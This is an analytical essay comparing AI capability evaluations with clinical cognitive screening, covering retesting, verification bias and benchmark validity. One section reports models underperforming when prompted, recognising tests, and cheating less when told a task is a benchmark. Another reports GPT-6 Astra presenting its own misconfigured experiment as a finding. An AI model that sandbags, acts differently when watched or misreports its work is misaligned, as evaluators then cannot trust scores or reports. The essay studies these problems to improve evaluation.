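| Coronavirus–ACE2 | New | 0.43 | 0.42 |

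Astra did worse than Sol on both retired tests but better on the new SHP2 test, so it wouldn't make sense to convert between those scores. The models scored almost the same on the other two tests. The tests may measure different skills, or some of the differences may be noise. Using the version of Astra that almost never refuses would halve its lead over Sol on the SHP2 test (0.35 instead of 0.40) but put it slightly ahead of Sol on the coronavirus test (0.45). Testing more models, including some much weaker than these two, would help to settle this.

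Evaluators also need to rerun the old models instead of copying their published scores. OpenAI warns readers not to compare scores directly across its system cards, because its tests and graders change. Its models' ExploitBench scores rose slightly when OpenAI changed the scoring and the software that runs the test. Developers therefore have to keep their old models available for these reruns.

Counting refusals as correct answers can also create a false trend, because a model that refuses more often may seem to know more. *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on Astra's launch, argues that the few large jumps in the model's biology scores probably come from counting refusals this way.

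Harder questions may also be the wrong replacement for a saturated test. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested Astra before its release, and OpenAI published some of the results. Astra scored slightly lower than Sol on one set of questions (65.9% against 66.5%) and clearly lower on another (61.6% against 67.6%). But when the models had to rebuild biological AI systems from published papers, Astra reached 83% of the published performance and Sol 69%. An evaluator who only replaced old questions with new ones could have missed that gain.

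### When to test again

More training is the obvious reason to retest a model, and developers can measure it in compute. But an unchanged model can also become more capable in practice, because people give it new tools or find better ways to use it. People don't always announce these improvements, so it makes sense to retest after a fixed time as well.

A model's score depends heavily on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools, keeps its notes, retries failed steps or divides work among helpers. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of SRE-Bench tasks on its first attempt and 99.2% within four attempts. A scaffold that can detect success and retry up to three times would raise the score from 88.0% to 99.2% without any change to the model.

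Sol's score rose from 55.9% to 68.7% with the same number of attempts. If its attempts had been independent and the tasks equally hard, four attempts would have raised its score to 96%. Sol must have failed some tasks almost every time, and a better tool might help with those tasks when another attempt doesn't.

Developers may also use a model in a new product that does more with it. Less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI added an appendix to the model's system card to cover dots, which are always-on agents that run on Astra. A low score on shorter tasks may not hold for an agent that runs continuously.

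An evaluator who tests a new model with a better scaffold should retest the old model with that scaffold too. Otherwise, the evaluator can't tell whether a difference in scores comes from the model or the scaffold.

The number of questions limits how small a gain a retest can detect. TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions, so when two models score near 50%, the difference between them has a standard error of up to about 5.7 points, and a gain of less than 9 points could be luck. Comparing the models question by question reduces this error somewhat. Running each model many times removes the luck in individual attempts, but not the luck in which questions ended up in the test.

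Frequent retesting also produces more false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a developer who tests every week should expect two or three a year. Requiring a second positive result on an alternate set of questions would reduce that to about one every eight years if the errors were independent, but the developer would also miss more real gains.

### Effort and models that recognise tests

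Two scores are comparable only if the person tried equally hard both times. Neuropsychologists check this with tasks that look difficult but that most impaired people can do. In some, a person sees 50 pictures and later picks each one out of a pair. Someone who remembered nothing would get about 25 right by guessing. Guessing would produce a score of 15 or less only about once in 300 times, so a person who scores that low probably knew the answers and avoided them.

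These checks work because clinicians know what impaired people can normally do. Nobody knows in advance what a new AI model should be able to do, so a suspiciously low score is harder to recognise. Scores below chance aren't a reliable sign of deliberate underperformance either. Astra's 0.0% on the protein-binding test is lower than blind guessing might produce, but a habit of naming several candidates would explain it. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a different test, it still answered 68.9% of the questions correctly.

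The AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that models can sometimes underperform when prompted to. As of its December 2025 trends report, it had no evidence that they did so spontaneously, according to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). Also in December 2025, AISI published a trial of ten methods for detecting underperformance.

A model that recognises a test may also behave better than usual. This matters most in alignment evaluations, which measure how a model acts rather than what it can do. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warned that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

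The 96% doesn't mean that Mythos was sure it was being tested, or that it acted differently as a result. It is also like a sensitivity without a specificity, because it doesn't include how often the model wonders about tests during real work. If that happens just as often, the model's suspicion doesn't help it tell tests from real work.

Anthropic also has a stricter measure, for which it looks for signs inside the model that it treated a situation as a test and let this affect a choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 met this standard in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

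An evaluator can measure that change by giving a model the same task with and without a statement that the task is a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried this on a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it concerns behaviour rather than ability.

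Evaluators could make the same comparison on capability tests, and a reliable difference would be a good reason to distrust a low score. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence for trusting the score, because a model that almost always suspects it is being tested may behave the same way with or without the label.

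## Checking whether the two stages catch what they should

A reassuring score can be wrong even when a model isn't hiding its ability. To find out how often a short battery misses something, evaluators have to give the long battery to people or models that passed the short one. In the best studies of clinical screens, everyone takes both the screen and the full assessment, and the specialists who make the diagnosis don't know the screening scores. But full assessments are expensive, and doctors have little reason to order hours of testing for someone who passed the screen. Researchers who rely on ordinary clinic records therefore tend to have a diagnosis for most people who failed the screen but few who passed.

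### When mostly positives get the long battery

Suppose 1,000 people, 100 of them impaired, take a screen with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity. All 150 people who test positive go on to the full assessment, along with a random tenth of the 850 who test negative.

| | Impaired | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, fully assessed | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Negative, fully assessed | 4 | 81 | 85 |
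| Negative, not assessed | 36 | 729 | 765 |

A researcher who used only the 235 people with a full assessment would find that the screen caught 60 of 64 cases, an apparent sensitivity of 94%, and cleared 81 of 171 healthy people, an apparent specificity of 47%. The error from leaving out people without a full assessment is called verification bias. If nobody who screened negative had a full assessment, the apparent sensitivity would be 100% however bad the screen was.

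The predictive values are still right. Among the people with a full assessment, 40% of positive results and 95% of negative results are correct, the same as in the whole group. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes used this fact in a correction they published in 1983:

corrected sensitivity = N₊p₊ / (N₊p₊ + N₋p₋)

N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of people who tested positive and negative, and p₊ and p₋ are the shares of fully assessed people in each group who were found to be impaired. Here p₋ is 4 out of 85, which implies 40 missed cases among the 850 negatives. The corrected sensitivity is 60 / (60 + 40), or 60%. The same correction returns the specificity to 90%.

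The correction assumes that impaired people are no more likely to get the full assessment than unimpaired people with the same screening result. Doctors often break this assumption for good reasons, for example by referring a man whose wife is worried about him even though he passed the screen. If such referrals brought 20 of the 40 missed cases into the group of 85, the formula would estimate 200 missed cases and a sensitivity of 23%.

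Researchers can partly solve this by estimating missed cases separately for each group they have recorded. Suppose 200 of the 850 people passed only narrowly, and 30 of the 40 missed cases are among them. The researchers assess 60 of these 200 and find 9 cases, then assess 65 of the other 650 and find one. Treating all 125 as a single sample would suggest 68 missed cases, because the sample includes too many people who passed narrowly. Scaling up each group separately gives the correct figures of 30 and 10.

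No formula can make up for a lack of data. In the first example, the estimate of missed cases depends on four people. Allowing only for chance, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 99, which puts the sensitivity between 38% and 85%.

### The same mistake in AI

An AI developer that can stop after a reassuring result on a short battery is likely to collect the same lopsided evidence. OpenAI intends its deep dives to check the automated tests, but its framework doesn't require them for models that passed. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group can request deep dives for models whose automated results suggest they have reached or are nearing a Critical threshold. If most deep dives are done on high-scoring models, the company will learn how often a high score is a false alarm but very little about the dangerous models it has missed.

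One miss can also affect later models. If OpenAI has judged a model to be below High, the framework ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for models fine-tuned, compressed or distilled from it, unless there is reason to believe they have become significantly more capable. This saves a lot of repeated testing, but if the original judgement was wrong, the mistake carries over to every derived model.

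The remedy is to give the long battery to some of the models that passed the short one. The developer should decide in advance what share to test, then choose the models at random once the short results are in. If staff choose them instead, they may pick the models that are easiest to test or that they already suspect, and the correction won't work. The developer can still test a larger share of the models that passed narrowly, as long as it chooses at random within each group and scales up each group's results separately.

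Suppose a developer runs its short battery on 40 versions of its models in a year, and 34 pass. It gives the long battery to the six that failed and to ten of the 34 that passed, and finds no dangerous ability in those ten. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because if seven of the 34 had the ability, a random ten would miss all seven about 6% of the time.

Models that pass the short battery need the same long battery as models that fail it. If a developer instead assumes that a released model was safe because nobody has reported misuse, it is checking the models that passed against a much weaker standard and will count many misses as correct results.

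Developers have an advantage over doctors in checking old screening results, because a saved AI model doesn't change. A patient who passed a screen last year may have declined since then, so a full assessment today can't show whether last year's result was right. A developer can give the long battery to an old model months later, perhaps with better tools than it had at the time, and find out what the short battery missed.

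### A condition nobody wants to observe

All of this assumes that the long battery is accurate. Doctors can check this for dementia because its definition depends on how a person functions in daily life. A daughter can say whether her father still pays his bills, and if specialists have wrongly cleared him, his condition will probably become obvious within a few years.

AI thresholds refer to harm that evaluators are trying to prevent. Under OpenAI's framework, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company gives a danger its closest monitoring only if it can find or build tests that "closely track" the potential for such harm. Nobody can directly check whether a test does this without letting the harm happen, so the long battery has to serve as the reference standard, though its own accuracy is unknown.

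OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is a partial exception. A model can reach Critical by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The company could observe this in its own records, much as a doctor observes daily function. But the framework calls this a lagging indicator, because the acceleration is already under way by then. The framework's alternative, a leading indicator, is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which could appear earlier but is harder to define.

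Another problem is that a developer may release only a few frontier models a year, while a clinic can compare a screen with thousands of diagnoses. Because those models often share similar training data and methods, a test that misses a dangerous ability in one will probably miss it in the next. If the test's errors on twelve models have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the twelve provide about as much information as 12 / (1 + 11 × 0.5), or roughly two, independent models. Catching the danger in 11 out of 12 models would therefore be much weaker evidence for the battery than it sounds.

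For ordinary work, AI evaluators do have something like a reference standard, such as the professionals' work on the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports pass rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. These models also had better supporting software than earlier ones, which may account for some of the increase in scores. Still, the comparison with a professional makes clear what a pass means, and harmless work like this is a good place to check how well short benchmarks predict the results of longer tests.

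### A tie on the benchmarks, a gap at work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has run such a check. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, so it is a kind of short battery for general ability. Epoch has also tried leading models on work done by its own staff.

In the first round, in October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, data centre research and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee, and one attempt at each task with no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

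Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place with an average of 65%, which means that the models' work met 65% of the requirements on the checklists for human employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). They may have met the easier requirements, so the score doesn't mean that they were 65% of the way to doing the job. Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it.

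*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that six models took part again in November, and again none met the standard for employees. This time the two leaders were roughly tied on the benchmark index, but at work Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

If Epoch's work were a dangerous ability with a threshold at 75%, the index would have failed as a screen, because any cut-off would have flagged both models or cleared both, and so misclassified one of them.

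A combined score can hide differences between fields. In an earlier comparison, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put GPT-6 Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 on the overall index, by 166 to 164, but behind it on software engineering, by 164 to 167. An evaluator worried about one danger should therefore look at the benchmarks closest to it, not at the overall score.

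The longer test also exposed mistakes that a question with a set answer might not. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their word limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Hong and colleagues found that the AI models were generally better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at tasks that needed judgement.

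The size of November's gap is uncertain. If Epoch again used about 11 tasks, and the difference between the two models varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. The true gap could then be anywhere from almost nothing to 34 points. Epoch also changes its tasks as models improve. For example, it removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. This keeps the test difficult, but the average then covers only work that models still struggle with.

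### Help for novices in a laboratory

A larger disagreement between short and long tests comes from biology. By mid-2025, leading AI models outscored experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. If those tests predict danger well, the same models should have helped beginners do much better in a real laboratory.

Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, tested this in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Shen Zhou Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. All of them had internet access, but 77 could also use leading AI models, while the other 76 had AI tools blocked. For eight weeks, both groups worked on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the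 results didn't know which group each sample came from.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Cell culture, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The main result, in the first row, shows no sign that AI helped. But only nine people completed the core tasks, so the estimate is very imprecise. The data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI more than doubling it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, the trial would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as it had.

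The organisers had expected more people to succeed. They planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a separate survey of experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. This long battery had a floor effect, because the tasks were so hard that most beginners failed with or without AI.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The steps aren't independent, since someone who fails an early step can't complete the later ones, so this is weaker evidence than the count suggests. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight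 than the main result.

Experts usually write the benchmark questions, and they know which details matter. A beginner may not know what to ask, or may not notice a wrong answer. In the trial, the models often gave incorrect answers on one of the more technical tasks. People who used AI more did no better on the cell culture task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Participants may also have lacked practice, since they had only four hours of training in using AI.

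The trial's comparison is unusually close to the one in OpenAI's High threshold for biology, which compares the help a model gives novices with the help available from 2021 tools. A group with internet access but no AI is a reasonable stand-in for novices using those tools. However, participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. They could therefore have succeeded at every task and still been unable to do the whole job alone.

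The result is also old. The trial ended in August 2025, a year before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the paper came out in February 2026. An AI developer shouldn't use it to argue that current models are safe. The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect, so it doesn't prove that the benchmarks had raised a false alarm. But it shows that a high benchmark score isn't enough to establish that a model helps beginners.

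### Giving the MoCA to chatbots

A cut-off can also lose its meaning when evaluators apply it to a new kind of test-taker. In a study for the BMJ's light-hearted Christmas issue in December 2024, Dayan, Uliel and Koplewitz gave the MoCA to several leading chatbots. By the usual standard, most of them had signs of mild cognitive impairment. GPT-4o scored 26 out of 30, just enough to pass, while GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 25 and Gemini 1.0 scored 16. The chatbots did badly on visual tasks such as drawing a clock.

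These models are long out of date, but the study still illustrates the problem well. A score of 25 is a warning sign in an older person because researchers have compared MoCA scores with diagnoses in thousands of older people. There is no such diagnosis for a chatbot. An older person who can't draw a clock has probably lost the ability, while a chatbot that can't draw one may never have had it. The older chatbots also did worse than the newer ones, but that isn't a sign of decline, since each was no more capable when it was released.

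AI evaluators make a similar inference when they set an indicative threshold from human scores, as OpenAI did with twelve PhD-level experts on one of its biology tests. An expert who does well on written troubleshooting questions can usually handle the equipment and notice when something looks wrong. A model with the same score may lack those skills, or it may have others that no human expert has. The human score is a reasonable starting point, but evaluators need to check it against what models with that score can do.

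### Whether screening helps anyone

An accurate screen can still do no good. Doctors usually recommend screening only if finding a condition early improves people's lives, and nobody has shown that it does for cognitive impairment.

In 2020, the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises American doctors on screening, found too little evidence to weigh the benefits against the harms of screening older adults without symptoms for cognitive impairment, but it did not advise against doing so. In October 2026, Murciasalud's *Is routine screening for mild cognitive impairment indicated for adults over 65*, an evidence summary from a Spanish regional health service, still listed the Task Force among several bodies that either don't support such screening or discourage it. The same bodies consider it appropriate for doctors to ask older patients about their memory at check-ups, and to investigate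 if the patient or a relative is worried.

Murciasalud also describes a review of 287 studies with more than 280,000 participants, done to inform the Task Force. Many of the studies measured how accurately tests detect impairment, but only one, the Indiana CHOICE trial, was a randomised trial of screening itself. It randomly assigned 4,005 older primary care patients to be screened or not. After 12 months, quality of life did not differ significantly between the two groups. The trial also found no sign that screening made people more depressed or anxious.

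A trial like this could easily miss a real benefit to the few people diagnosed. Suppose 10% of the patients have unrecognised impairment, the screen flags 70% of them, and half of those agree to a full assessment. Only 3.5% of the screened group then receive a diagnosis. Even if diagnosis improves their quality of life by half a standard deviation, a large effect, the average for the whole group rises by less than 0.02 standard deviations. With about 2,000 people in each group, chance can produce differences of 0.06. The trial is good evidence against a large average benefit from screening, but it doesn't show that early diagnosis is useless for those who receive it.

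The review found no proof of that benefit either. It was unclear whether the available treatments and support make an important difference to patients or their caregivers when doctors find MCI early.

More recent evidence concerns the free annual wellness visit that Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, offers its members. *Annual wellness visits, cognitive function, and early dementia diagnosis* (Grover and Burt, 2026) describes a study in which people who had these visits were more likely to have MCI identified sooner. That is encouraging if the aim is early diagnosis, but people who go to check-ups may differ from those who don't. For example, they may see doctors more often or be quicker to mention a problem.

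An earlier diagnosis can also look like a benefit even when it doesn't change the course of the disease. Suppose a woman will develop dementia at 80 whatever anyone does. If her doctor finds MCI at 75 instead of 77, the time from diagnosis to dementia will be five years instead of three. A study that counted the years from diagnosis would make her decline look slower, although she gained no healthy time. The earlier diagnosis helps her only if she uses the two extra years, perhaps to treat something that is making her memory worse or to arrange her finances while she still can.

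### What a positive AI evaluation changes

An AI evaluation helps only if a positive result leads to action that reduces harm. On paper, OpenAI's framework requires substantial action. For example, if a model reaches Critical, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. With GPT-6 Astra, the first warning did lead OpenAI to tighten its controls before it had proof.

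The same test result could also lead to weaker safeguards depending on what competitors do. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if it confirms that another company has released a model with High or Critical ability without comparable safeguards. It can do so only if it judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change publicly, and stays more protective than the other company.

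Better detection also prevents little additional harm if the safeguards are weak. Suppose a company detects 90% of dangerous models, and its safeguards prevent half of the harm those models would cause. Together, detection and safeguards prevent 45% of the harm. Raising detection to 99% would increase this to only 49.5%, while improving the safeguards to prevent 80% would increase it to 72%. This company should spend any additional money on safeguards rather than a more sensitive test.

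An equivalent of the Indiana trial would be hard to run for AI. A company can't responsibly release some dangerous models without testing them, and a disaster that doesn't happen leaves no record. But the company can measure some intermediate results, such as how quickly it tightens controls after a warning and whether its safeguards withstand attacks by outside experts.

A company could also write down its release plans before seeing the test results, including which safeguards it would use if it had no results, and then compare that plan with what it did. If positive results almost never changed the plan, either the company was already taking enough precautions or it was ignoring its tests. Outside experts could find out which by trying to get past the safeguards.
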